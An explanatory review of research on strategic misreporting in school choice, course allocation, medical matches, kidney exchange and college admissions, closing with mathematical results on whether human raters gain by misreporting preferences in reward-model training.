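Pathak and Sönmez analyzed school choice when "sincere" families rank schools honestly and "sophisticated" families submit the best possible list given what everyone else submits. In equilibrium, where no sophisticated family can do better by changing its list, the Boston mechanism produces the same results as a stable assignment with altered priorities. These priorities put sophisticated students in the top tier at every school, but put a sincere student in the top tier only at their first choice, in the second tier at their second choice, and so on. The official priorities only order students within each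 tier.

Their example has three students and three schools with one place each. Call the schools Ash, Birch and Cedar.

| Student | True ranking | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | Birch, Ash, Cedar | Sophisticated |
| Hugo | Birch, Cedar, Ash | Sophisticated |
| Ines | Ash, Birch, Cedar | Sincere |

Ash's priority order is Hugo, Gita, then Ines; Birch's is Ines, Hugo, then Gita. If Gita ranked honestly, she would lose Birch to Hugo, find that Ines had already taken Ash, and end up at Cedar. So she ranks Ash first and gets the place ahead of Ines. Ines is then considered at Birch, where she has top priority, but Hugo's place there is already final, so she gets Cedar, her last choice. Under deferred acceptance, Ines would get Birch, Gita would still get Ash, and Hugo would go to Cedar.

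Hugo is the one who gains from the Boston mechanism here, and his list is honest. Gita submits a false list and gets the same school she would have had under deferred acceptance. One participant's misreport can leave a second worse off and a third better off, so it is hard to identify who gained by looking for false reports.

Pathak and Sönmez prove that sophisticated students do at least as well in their best equilibrium under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance. Sincere students may gain or lose, because one sincere student can also get ahead of another. A sincere student who becomes sophisticated never does worse, but the other sophisticated students would prefer that no one else become sophisticated.

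The parents' group behaved much as this predicts. In June 2005, when almost everyone else at the public discussions favoured reform, its leader told the School Committee, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources". The leader proposed instead that staff warn families about risky lists at registration. *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023) also quotes a member who objected to officials talking "as if strategizing is a dirty word". The theory can't establish the group's motives. The group was open to any parent, and one trying to guard an advantage would be unlikely to recruit.

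### Why Boston changed its rule and Seattle changed back

Boston's School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance in July 2005. The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, had argued that a strategy-proof procedure "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. Officials also thought the old system was eroding trust. In a presentation that Sönmez reproduces, they described assignment as a high-stakes gamble in which families knew neither their own lottery numbers nor other families' choices.

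A further reason was that officials complained they couldn't tell from the rankings which schools families wanted, because so many of the choices were strategic. Boston needed to know because it was debating whether to redraw its school zones. An AI developer would have a worse version of this problem, since it has nothing like playground gossip or a housing market to check its raters' comparisons against.

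England drew a similar conclusion and banned the Boston mechanism in 2007, as Pathak and Sönmez record in their work on school reforms there and in Chicago.

Seattle adopted deferred acceptance in 1999 but returned to the Boston mechanism for the 2011–12 school year, over the objections of many families. The district said its new plan was partly meant to cut transport costs. The only plausible explanation Sönmez came across was that families who could safely rank distant schools did so, and the district had to bus their children there. If that is right, the district preferred a manipulable rule because it would discourage families from ranking distant schools they wanted.

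### A priority line through Cambridge

A cleaner test comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a version of the Boston mechanism let families rank three programmes and gave each child priority at the two schools closest to home. In *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, Agarwal and Somaini (2018) used the rankings of 2,128 kindergarten applicants from 2004 to 2008 to compare families just either side of the line where this priority ended. These families should like a school about equally, so if rankings jump at the line, the priority itself is probably influencing them.

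Agarwal and Somaini found that the chance of a family ranking a school first fell by 5.75 percentage points at the boundary where priority ended. The drop was 7.27 points at competitive schools and about 2 points at the rest, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When they repeated the test at a false boundary, where priority did not change, they found almost no jump. They also found no sign that house prices responded to the priority, which makes it less likely that families keen on a school had moved to get priority there.

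Children who paid for lunch competed for separate seats from those who got it free or at a reduced price, and competition was much stiffer among those who paid. One school, Graham & Parks, filled up every year before it reached paid-lunch applicants without priority, even those who had ranked it first. At competitive schools the jump was 11 points for paid-lunch families and an insignificant 1.5 for the others. Paid-lunch families had more reason to be strategic, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that richer parents were shrewder.

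Agarwal and Somaini then estimated families' true preferences by assuming that each family picks the list with the best expected result, given realistic odds of admission. On that assumption, 83% of students got the school they had ranked first, but only 72% got their real favourite. In a version of the model that allows some families to rank schools sincerely, about a third do.

The average student did slightly better under this manipulable rule than under deferred acceptance, by the equivalent of living 0.08 miles closer to school. Sincere students also gained on average, because sophisticated families avoided the most popular schools and left more room for sincere families who ranked those schools first. If everyone is assumed to report truthfully, the average student does better under deferred acceptance.

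This seems to conflict with the story of Ines. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2018) explains the difference by how schools break ties. Pathak and Sönmez assume that each school has a complete priority order that everyone knows. In practice, many applicants have equal priority and a lottery decides between them. A family known to rank its favourite first, whatever the competition, can then deter others who don't want to risk competing with it. Babaioff and colleagues prove that in large random markets a constant fraction of students would be better off ranking schools sincerely, provided the others know that these students are sincere, or at least that people like them usually are.

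Evidence from elsewhere is just as mixed. Babaioff and colleagues report that a study of Barcelona had much the same findings as the Cambridge one, while a study of a Beijing neighbourhood found that sincere students gained more than sophisticated ones. Research in Amsterdam supported deferred acceptance. The evidence therefore doesn't show that other people's gaming always harms honest families, although it clearly harmed some in Boston badly.

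### Wake County's second log-in

All these studies infer strategy from the rankings themselves, but Dur, Hammond and Morrill (2018), in *Identifying the Harm of Manipulable School-Choice Mechanisms*, looked for it in what families did before submitting. They studied Wake County, North Carolina, the fifteenth-largest school district in the United States according to *uneven playing fields in school choice* (2018). They classed a student as sophisticated if someone logged into the application website more than once. Sophisticated students were 9.6 percentage points more likely to get a good assignment.

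The measure does not depend on a model of what families want, but it is crude. A second log-in could mean that a parent was studying the competition, or only that the parent was undecided or unusually conscientious. Such parents may differ from others in ways unrelated to tactics.

### Course allocation at Harvard

In *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*, Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon (2012) studied the draft that allocated elective courses at Harvard Business School, which gave students a different incentive to misreport their preferences. Each student submitted a ranking of courses, and a computer chose for them, one course per round. It went through the students in a random order in the first round and reversed the order in each later round.

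Suppose a student's favourite course never fills up, but their second favourite fills in the first round. A student who ranks the two honestly gets only the favourite. Ranking the second favourite first gets them both, because the computer picks that course in round one and the favourite in round two. The general tactic is to move popular courses up the list and unpopular ones down.

Budish and Cantillon could compare the rankings students submitted with evidence of their underlying preferences, which most researchers in this field don't have. The students had manipulated the draft in the way one would expect from the incentives, and this left them worse off as a group. When students rush for the courses they expect to fill, those courses fill sooner, and even students who would prefer to be honest have to join in. A student who overestimates a course's popularity also wastes an early pick.

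Budish and Cantillon found that average welfare was higher under the manipulable draft, even with students gaming it, than under random serial dictatorship, the obvious strategy-proof alternative. Under that system, students go in random order and each chooses a whole timetable at once. The first students fill their last few slots with courses they barely care about, taking places that later students badly want. A developer who replaces a manipulable way of collecting preferences with a strategy-proof one may likewise get honest answers but produce worse outcomes from them.

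### British hospitals that made private deals

People in the school cases gamed the mechanism but kept using it, while some British doctors and hospitals stopped using theirs. From the late 1960s, several regions of the National Health Service set up central matches to place new medical graduates in their first posts. Graduates ranked posts, hospital consultants ranked graduates, and each region chose its own procedure. Alvin Roth's *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry-Level Labor Markets* (1991) compared how long these matches lasted.

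The schemes in Edinburgh and Cardiff survived and produced stable matches, meaning that no graduate and consultant would both have preferred each other to what they got. Newcastle, Birmingham and Sheffield used priority rules. Newcastle's clearinghouse multiplied the graduate's rank for a post by the consultant's rank for the graduate and filled the pairings with the lowest products first. A pair who ranked each other first had a product of 1 and were certain to match. All three regions eventually abandoned their schemes. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues place the Boston mechanism in the same family as these priority rules and blame the same incentive problems for the British failures.

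Under a rule like Newcastle's, the safest plan is to agree on a match beforehand and then rank each other first. Before the scheme ended, about 80% of the lists submitted there named only one choice. Roth took this as a sign that graduates and consultants were agreeing on matches privately and using the scheme to record them. This coordinated misreporting removes almost all the information from the reports, because a list with one name doesn't show who else the graduate would have been glad to work for.

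The sample is only seven or eight regional markets, and the pattern has two exceptions. Unstable schemes survived at Cambridge and at the London Hospital. Both were small and served the institutions' own students, and Roth suggested that social pressure might have discouraged private deals there. A laboratory experiment by John Kagel and Roth (2000) helps address the concern that the regions differed in other ways. Paid participants who had been making costly early matches mostly stopped when the experimenters introduced an Edinburgh-style procedure, but not when they introduced a Newcastle-style one.

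### Kidney exchange and the pairs hospitals keep

Kidney exchange shows how organised participants behave when they can choose what to report. A patient may have a willing donor whose kidney the patient's body would reject. If each donor in two such pairs is compatible with the other pair's patient, the donors can swap recipients. National platforms look for these swaps among the pairs that hospitals register, and can find more swaps when there are more pairs.

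A hospital with two patient-donor pairs who fit each other can arrange the swap itself. These tend to be easy-to-match pairs, for example with donors of blood type O, whose kidneys suit patients of any blood type. On a national platform, each pair might have made a transplant possible for a hard-to-match pair elsewhere, for four transplants instead of two. The hospital's own patients gain nothing from the extra transplants, and the platform's plan might leave one of them out. So the hospital has reason to keep its easy pairs to itself and register the hard ones. It misreports by leaving pairs out, without stating a false blood type for anyone.

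In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019), Nikhil Agarwal, Itai Ashlagi and colleagues found that American hospitals arranged most exchange transplants themselves, without the national platforms. They estimated that fixing the resulting inefficiencies could increase these transplants by 30% to 63%. Some hospitals withhold patients and donors to game the matching algorithm, but others stay away largely because of the administrative costs and platform fees.

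Economists proposed a crediting scheme in which a hospital earns points for registering a pair that helps the platform make other matches, and later uses them to get better treatment for its own patients. The National Kidney Registry, a large American platform, has adopted a version of this idea. A points scheme works only if the platform can calculate what each pair contributes. Kidney platforms can do this using blood types and antibodies, which doctors measure, but no comparable measure exists for a rater's opinion.

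Getting such rewards adopted is difficult even in medicine. Sönmez describes a related proposal for patients who could take their own donor's kidney. If they joined an exchange to help someone else, they would get priority for a deceased donor's kidney if their transplant later failed. Sönmez thinks this could easily double the effectiveness of kidney exchange, but has not managed to get it adopted. One obstacle is that it would combine two allocation systems that are usually run by different bodies.

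### When people game, and how well they do it

People seem to respond to an incentive when they can see it. Cambridge published its rule and had kept it for years. The Charlotte-Mecklenburg district in North Carolina never made its precise mechanism clear. An earlier study of that district, cited by Agarwal and Somaini, found no change in the average quality of the schools families ranked when neighbourhood boundaries moved. Agarwal and Somaini think the difference in publicity may explain why families in the two places behaved differently.

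People also learn to game the rules through repetition and from others who have done it before. A family may choose a kindergarten only once, but a transplant centre registers patients every month. One Boston father told the School Committee in 2005 that he had been through the selection process twelve times with four children. Every year, he and his wife took dozens of calls from other parents and advised them not to rank their real first choice first.

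Income is a weaker predictor of gaming than it might seem. In Cambridge, better-off families also faced stiffer competition. In Boston, the children left without a place came from every zone and ethnic group, and the children who had made the clearest mistakes were only slightly more likely than other applicants to receive subsidised lunches.

Families who try to game school admissions often misjudge their chances. Nearly one in five Boston applicants listed oversubscribed schools as both of their top choices, and 27% of those got none of the schools on their list. For *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* (2020), Adam Kapor, Christopher Neilson and Seth Zimmerman surveyed families in New Haven, Connecticut, about their chances of admission. The families' estimates were often far from the true odds, and they helped predict how the families ranked schools. When these errors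 are taken into account, switching to deferred acceptance would have made families better off. An analyst who assumed that families knew the odds would have concluded the opposite, which is a reason for caution about the Cambridge result.

People who rate AI answers get far less feedback than any of these participants. A family finds out within months whether its gamble worked, but a rater who marks down a chatbot's answer will probably never learn whether that changed the model. Individual raters therefore have little chance to become good at gaming. A group whose members compare notes and test the model after each update would have a better chance.

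## Why people misreport even when honesty is their best strategy

Under deferred acceptance, an applicant can never get a better place by submitting a false ranking, but many people submit one anyway. Economists have seen this in laboratories, where the experimenters assign each participant's preferences and so know what the honest ranking is. They have also seen it in real admissions systems, where some rankings are recognizably false because the applicant has turned down free money. Most of these misreports leave the applicant no worse off, but they make the rankings a poor record of what people want.

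### Experiments with assigned preferences

Research on this began with an experiment by Yan Chen and Tayfun Sönmez, published in 2006. In each session, 36 students competed for 36 places at seven schools, and earned more for getting a school they had been assigned to prefer. They ranked the schools once, under a single mechanism, without knowing anyone else's preferences. Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, count 432 participants and report that 55% to 72% of those under deferred acceptance ranked the schools honestly, depending on how the experimenters designed the preferences. Che and colleagues report that in one version of the experiment, 72% were honest under deferred acceptance, 50% under top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof, and fewer than 14% under the Boston mechanism.

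The mechanism made a large difference, but more than a quarter of participants misreported even when doing so could not help them. In later experiments, the share of participants who reported honestly under deferred acceptance has ranged from 16% to more than 90%.

Nearly all of these participants were students, while the people who rank schools in real life are mostly parents. Freer and colleagues therefore recruited 324 parents around Colchester in England, and 216 students, and put them in groups of 18 competing for 18 places at seven schools. A parent earned £55 for a place at their top school, £40 for their second and so on down to £2 for their last. Half the students played for the same amounts and the rest for half as much. Participants could see how many places each school had, how many others had priority over them there, and how many others had it as their top school.

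All the students and a third of the parents used deferred acceptance. The other parents used one of two manipulable alternatives. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance overrides some priorities to give students better places, and the rank-minimising mechanism ignores priorities to give the best possible average assigned rank. The last two columns of the table compare each participant's result with what an honest ranking would have earned them with everyone else's ranking unchanged.

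| Participants and mechanism | Ranked honestly | Lost by misreporting | Gained by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, deferred acceptance | 26% | 13% | 0% |
| Parents, efficiency-adjusted | 29% | 27% | 0% |
| Parents, rank-minimising | 23% | 41% | 6% |
| Students, deferred acceptance, full payments | 26% | 19% | 0% |
| Students, deferred acceptance, half payments | 18% | 21% | 0% |

About three in four parents misreported under deferred acceptance, but fewer than one in five of those lost anything by it. Those who did lose ended up an average of 2.4 places lower on their own preference list. Parents misreported about as often under the two manipulable mechanisms, where misreporting hurt more of them. They used the same tactics under all three, moving down schools they thought they had no chance of getting and moving up popular ones. This looks more like a general rule of thumb about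 competition than a response to the particular mechanism.

These honesty rates are far below those Chen and Sönmez found. One possible reason is that Freer and colleagues told participants about the competition at each school, which gave them something to strategise about.

The experiment also tested for plain errors. Four of the 18 people in each group were guaranteed a place at their favorite school because they ranked high enough in its priority order. Freer and colleagues call it an obvious mistake for these people to list another school first. Students made this mistake 33% of the time and parents 8%. The parents' figure combines two mechanisms, and under deferred acceptance only one parent in 24 made the mistake. The samples are small, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. Parents rarely made the obvious mistake but misreported about as often as students overall, so many of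 their misreports were probably deliberate.

### Applicants who turned down money

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know an applicant's true ranking. But some admissions systems let people rank the same course twice, once with funding and once without. An applicant who ranks the unfunded place higher, or lists only that one, has almost certainly misreported.

Israel has used a version of deferred acceptance for graduate places in psychology since 2014. In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the 704 lists from the first two years that included an unfunded place on a programme that also offered funded ones. Of these, 137 (19.5%) left out the funded place or ranked it below the unfunded one. The scholarships had no conditions, were prestigious, and were worth from about $2,000 to more than $23,000 a year. The organisers kept the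 lists secret, so asking for money could not have made a bad impression on the university.

Among 289 lists with several such programmes, 24 put the funded place higher for one programme and not for another. A few applicants may really have preferred to go without funding, but they should then have felt that way about every programme, so this preference is unlikely to explain those 24 lists.

Few of these applicants, between 2% and 8%, lost a scholarship by visibly misreporting. Hassidim and colleagues corrected the lists of 130 such applicants one at a time and reran the match. When they moved the funded place to just above the unfunded one, three applicants won a scholarship. When they moved it to the top of the list, ten did. Other kinds of misreport don't show up in the records. In a telephone survey after the 2015 match, 59 of 292 applicants said they had ranked some programme higher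 or lower than they truly preferred it, and only 18 of those 59 had submitted a visibly false list.

Costly misreports were more common in Hungary, where about 100,000 people a year apply to college through a central system. In *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found that 11% of applicants passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices had consequences, costing $6,600 on average, so roughly one or two in every hundred applicants made a costly misreport. The Hungarian system is not fully strategy-proof, because applicants pay a small fee for each programme after the third. But the fee is the same whether or not they request the waiver, so not requesting it never helps.

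Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and YingHua He found similar behaviour in Australian college admissions. According to Meisner and von Wangenheim, between 1% and 20% of the misreports in that study left the applicant worse off.

American medical graduates have more reason than most people to understand deferred acceptance, because a version of it assigns them their first hospital jobs. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, recruited 1,714 medical students just after they had taken part in that match and gave them a similar task for money. Of these students, 23% misreported their preferences.

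Asking people directly gives less reliable figures. In an earlier survey by Rees-Jones, described by Hassidim and colleagues, 17% of 579 medical students said their submitted list did not match their true order of preference. Only 5% put this down to strategy. Most of the others mentioned things like family or location, which may have been part of what they wanted, so the 17% may overstate misreporting. The Israeli survey understated it, since only 29 of the 53 respondents whose lists were visibly false admitted it.

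### Hopelessness, disappointment and confusion

People misreport more when they expect to be rejected, and this is the best-supported finding about causes. In 2012 the Hungarian government sharply cut the number of tuition waivers in business and economics, law, and the social sciences. In an earlier version of their study, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (2018), Shorrer and Sóvágó found that misreports in those fields more than quadrupled. They used other fields, where little had changed, as a comparison. The same applicant was also more likely to leave out the waiver for a selective programme than for an easier one on the same list, which a general lack of ability or attention would not explain.

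Hassidim and colleagues found the same pattern in laboratory data from the economist Shengwu Li. Groups of four ranked four cash prizes worth between nothing and $1.25, and a computer gave each participant, in order of priority, the highest-ranked prize on their list that was still available. The best strategy was to rank the prizes by value, but 29% of the 720 lists were out of order. Before each round, participants learned their priority score, which the experimenters had drawn at random from 1 to 10. The same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the lowest score as with the highest.

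The simplest explanation is indifference, since an applicant who is sure of missing out on a waiver loses nothing by not asking for it. This accounts for the large share of harmless misreports, and for much of what happened in Hungary. It does not explain the costly ones unless the applicants had badly misjudged their chances. It also does not easily explain why 73 of the 652 Israeli lists that included both places on a programme put them in the wrong order, because misordering options saves no effort, whereas leaving out a hopeless one saves a little. In Li's data, a false list cost an average of 21 cents in a game where people earned about 64 cents a round, which is a substantial loss by the game's standards.

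Meisner and von Wangenheim offer an explanation in which the misreport is deliberate and, in a sense, rational. They assume that people compare what they get with what they had hoped for, and that disappointment hurts more than a pleasant surprise pleases. Suppose a student is certain of a local school worth 10 and has some chance, p, of a better school worth 20. If the student ranks the better school first, the expected value is

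10 + 10p − 10Lp(1 − p),

where L measures how much more the student feels losses than gains. The last term is the cost of possible disappointment. With L at 2 and a 10% chance, the total is 10 + 1 − 1.8, or 9.2. The student would rather skip the better school and have the local one, worth 10, without regrets. With a 60% chance the total is 10 + 6 − 4.8, or 11.2, and honesty is better. At this level of loss aversion, the student gives up on the better school whenever the chance is below one half.

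The theory also predicts that people who rank a school above several better ones will rank the best of those better schools lowest, because hoping for it and not getting in would hurt most. According to the theory, a student who truly ranks four schools A, B, C, D might submit C, B, A, D, but never C, A, B, D. The most common false lists in Li's data fit this prediction, but they are weaker evidence for loss aversion than they seem. The most valuable prizes are also the hardest to get, so someone who wrongly believed that the easiest prize to win should go first would often submit the same list.

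Hassidim and colleagues favour the explanation that people are confused about the rules. Most Israeli applicants who gave a reason for submitting a visibly false list said that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve their odds of admission. The second reason makes no sense under deferred acceptance, because asking for a scholarship first does not reduce the chance of an unfunded place. In a separate survey after the 2014 match, 18% of respondents thought there was an advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, even though the question included a statement that the organisers had made clear there was none. Most of the respondents who saw an advantage could not say what it was.

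The obvious mistakes in the Colchester experiment are harder to explain by anything other than confusion. A participant whose top school is certain to take them has no reason to give up hope or fear disappointment, yet about a third of the students in that position put another school first. The parents almost never did so under deferred acceptance, so confusion this basic can explain few of their misreports. Some parents may have misunderstood something subtler that mattered only when their place was uncertain.

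Studies disagree on whether people with higher cognitive ability misreport less. *The mechanism is truthful, Why aren't you?*, a review of several markets by Hassidim, Marciano and colleagues, links misreporting to lower cognitive ability and to the expectation of stronger competition. Freer and colleagues found that people who did better on a reasoning test were less likely to rank schools honestly. Both results could be right if some people misreport by mistake and others because they look for a clever strategy that doesn't exist.

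There is less evidence that people misreport because they distrust the system. Only three of the Israeli respondents who said they had moved a programme up or down gave distrust as their reason. But the interviewers had told respondents that they were calling on behalf of the people who ran the system, which may have discouraged that answer.

Bad advice surely leads some people to misreport, especially where a manipulable rule has only recently been replaced. The Boston father's advice to other parents not to rank their real favourite first made sense under the old mechanism but was wrong under the new one. But bad advice cannot be the whole explanation, since Li's participants misreported in a short laboratory game with no one to advise them.

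Universities and hospitals also influence rankings by telling applicants where they stand. *Ethical violations and discriminatory behavior in the MedPhys Match* covers two surveys of applicants for medical physics residencies. One respondent in ten had heard from at least one programme that it would not take them, and about three-quarters of those said this affected how they ranked programmes. They may not all have misreported their preferences. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2021), in *Response to “Misunderstanding the Match”*, accept that it can be reasonable to move a programme up after it shows strong interest, and an applicant may well lose enthusiasm for a programme that has shown no interest in them.

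### Procedures in which honesty is obvious

If people misreport because they cannot see that honesty is safe, a procedure that makes its safety easier to see should help. In 2017, Li proposed a standard for such procedures. A procedure is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a participant could depart from honesty, the worst outcome of staying honest is at least as good as the best outcome of departing from it.

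Two auctions show the difference. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each person writes down one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a vase is worth £50 to Nora. Her best strategy is to bid £50, but at worst she then gains nothing. If she bids £60, at best everyone else bids almost nothing and she gains nearly £50. She has to work through the other bids case by case to see why £60 is a mistake. If they are all below £50, she wins at the same price with either bid. Bidding £60 changes the result only if the highest other bid is between £50 and £60, and then she pays more than the vase is worth to her.

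In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. At £30, Nora can leave with nothing or stay in, and staying can't hurt her as long as she leaves at £50. Once the price reaches £50, staying can't gain her anything and may cost her money. She never has to think about what the others might do. Only the ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof, although both auctions give the vase to the person who values it most, at the price where the runner-up gives up, if everyone follows their best strategy.

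Deferred acceptance fails Li's standard for much the same reason as the sealed bid. An applicant who honestly ranks a popular school first may end up at their last choice, while one who ranks their second choice first may get into that school. Honesty therefore looks risky to an applicant who compares its worst outcome with the best outcome of lying. The applicant has to realise that, if everyone else's rankings stayed the same, the honest list would have done at least as well as the dishonest one.

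Participants in Li's prize game can also take turns choosing from the prizes that are left. The best choice is then the most valuable remaining prize. Meisner and von Wangenheim report that most of the mistakes disappeared in this version. They do not think this proves that confusion caused the mistakes, because their theory can explain the result too. Someone choosing from the remaining prizes already knows which ones they can have, so trying for the best one cannot lead to disappointment.

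School systems can make only limited use of this idea. Hassidim and colleagues cite a proof by Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski that, in general, no obviously strategy-proof procedure can produce the same assignments as deferred acceptance. People may also strategise even when honesty is "obviously" best in this sense, as participants did in an experiment described in the research blog post *Beyond Strategy-Proofness*. They relied on rules of thumb about their priority and the number of places.

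### Telling people that honesty is safe

An organiser can also keep the mechanism and explain it differently. Deferred acceptance is usually described as rounds of applications, provisional places and rejections, and it takes some thought to see from this why honesty is safe. Another accurate description starts with the applicant's menu, the schools that would take them given the priorities and everyone else's rankings. The applicant gets the school on the menu that they ranked highest. Because their own ranking doesn't affect the menu, a false one cannot add a school to it and may get them a worse school from it.

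Of the Colchester parents who used deferred acceptance, 88% passed a quiz on the mechanism within ten minutes, but only 26% then ranked the schools honestly. A person can follow every round correctly without noticing that a false ranking never helps.

Every email and letter that applicants received from the Israeli matching system or the departments advised them to submit their true preferences and warned that a false list could only hurt them. The website repeated this advice, and applicants who asked how the system worked got a full explanation and a link to a recorded lecture. The applicants were university graduates with months to prepare, yet about a fifth of the lists that could be checked were false.

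The advice may have prevented more misreports than it failed to stop, but this can't be checked because no comparable group of applicants went without it. Applicants who had not read the website's FAQ were more likely to rank a funded place below an unfunded one. Those who felt confident they could explain the system also said they misreported less. Neither pattern shows that the explanations worked, because careful applicants may both read more and make fewer mistakes.

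### Reliable assignments from unreliable rankings

A strategy-proof mechanism ensures that nobody gains by misreporting, but not that they lose by it. In the earlier example of three people rating an answer, the one who wanted a 3 could report 0 without moving the median, and so without being any worse off. The developer would still get a good rating, but also a false picture of how much people disagree.

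Artemov, Che and He proved a similar result for large matching markets. If applicants know their priorities and make only mistakes that leave them almost no worse off, nearly all of them could submit false lists and the assignments would still be close to those from honest lists. A school district that only wants to assign places well can therefore tolerate a lot of misreporting under deferred acceptance.

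Misreporting is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to learn people's preferences from the lists. A statistical test on data from 15 Swedish school districts rejected the assumption of truthful ranking in 66 of 75 datasets, although the test can also reject it when the researchers' model of preferences is wrong. Shorrer and Sóvágó point out that if families avoid ranking schools where they expect stiff competition, and children have priority at schools near home, the lists will exaggerate how much families care about distance.

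Artemov, Che and He used simulations to see how much this matters when a school system changes its policy. Predictions that assumed applicants would submit the same lists as before were wrong 40% of the time. When they instead inferred preferences from the places applicants got, the error rate fell below 5%. This method requires knowing which schools each applicant could have attended, and it assumes that applicants got the one they liked best.

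An AI developer usually needs accurate reports because a reward model learns from them, and the developer has no equivalent of final school placements to use instead. A strategy-proof training method would remove the incentive to lie, but raters might still exaggerate because they believe it works, or leave out a view they think has no chance.

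## Mathematical results on whether training from human feedback rewards honesty

Developers who pool people's comparisons are in effect running a vote, though they seldom think of it that way. The training has to combine conflicting preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose it. Researchers have worked out what that rule is and whether a rater can gain by lying under it. Depending on the assumptions, honesty is every rater's best strategy, raters have a mild reason to exaggerate, or a single liar can ruin the result for everyone else.

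### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a points system that Borda said he intended only for honest men. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. An answer's Borda count is the number of comparisons it would win if every rater compared it with every other answer.

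Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two raters rank them B, C, A. If all five are honest, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins. Now suppose two of A's three supporters pretend to like B least by picking C over B whenever they compare the two. The totals become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, so A wins. Voting theorists call this tactic burying. One of the two supporters acting alone could only have forced a tie.

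The Borda count appears because the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each answer's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. For the five honest raters, these scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

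None of the predictions is right, but A's two predictions add up to 120%, as do its two actual figures. B scores higher than A, even though three of the five raters prefer A to B, because B's unanimous win over C counts as much as a win over A would.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it only in a small synthetic experiment, where the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. They inferred the incentive to misreport from what voting theorists already knew about the Borda count, and did not look for it in real raters.

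They were at least as worried that each comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little reading but deprives a few of information that matters a great deal to them. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the highest average utility.

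### How exaggeration pays

Kleine Buening and colleagues studied methods that do try to measure how much things matter to each rater. In their model, the developer estimates a separate reward function from each rater's comparisons, then picks the answer with the highest average reward across raters. Each reward function is a list of weights on an answer's measurable features.

Their simplest counterexample has two raters and two features, say detail and caution. Answer X has half a unit of each, and answer Y has three quarters of a unit of detail and no caution. Rater 1 cares only about detail, with true weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about caution, with true weights (0, 1).

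| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's true utility | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Rater 2's true utility | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Rater 1's utility as reported with weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the misreport | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Rater 1 pretends to dislike caution, which makes the developer switch from X to Y. Rater 1's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 0.

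Rater 1 does prefer Y and lies only about how strongly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with rater 1's true weights would pick Y over X 56% of the time, compared with 68% for someone with the false weights, so rater 1 can carry out the lie by picking Y more often. A similar lie defeats MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to protect whichever rater is worst off, because rater 1 can pretend that X is worth nothing to them.

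One rater can also do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a worst case, illustrated here with example numbers. Ten raters each get a utility of 0.99 from X and nothing from Y. An eleventh gets nothing from X and 0.1 from Y. If everyone reports honestly, X totals 9.9 and Y totals 0.1, so X wins. But Y also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about, such as a particular style of punctuation. If the eleventh rater claims to give that feature a weight of 10, Y's reported total rises to 9.95 and Y wins. Actual total utility is then 0.1 instead of 9.9, and all of it goes to the eleventh rater.

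A rater telling this lie picks Y almost every time, whereas an honest rater with so slight a preference would pick it 52% of the time. The method treats consistency as a sign of strong feeling and lets one rater claim feelings as strong as those of the other ten combined. This is a serious flaw in a method that estimates each rater's intensity and then adds up the estimates. It matters much less in ordinary RLHF, which pools comparisons without recording who made them. If each of the eleven raters supplies the same number of comparisons, the same lie raises Y's share of the pooled votes only from 29% to 34%, and X still wins comfortably.

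### What it costs to remove the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that no strategy-proof training method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible social welfare, where k is the number of raters.

The proof treats the training method as a voting rule. Suppose a single prompt has several possible answers, and each of k raters values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost nothing. If the training method is strategy-proof, the corresponding voting rule is too. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the method must always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two answers. If it follows one rater, that rater's favourite may be nearly worthless to everybody else, giving a total value of about 1 when another answer would have given about k. If it chooses between two fixed answers, both may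 be nearly worthless to everyone.

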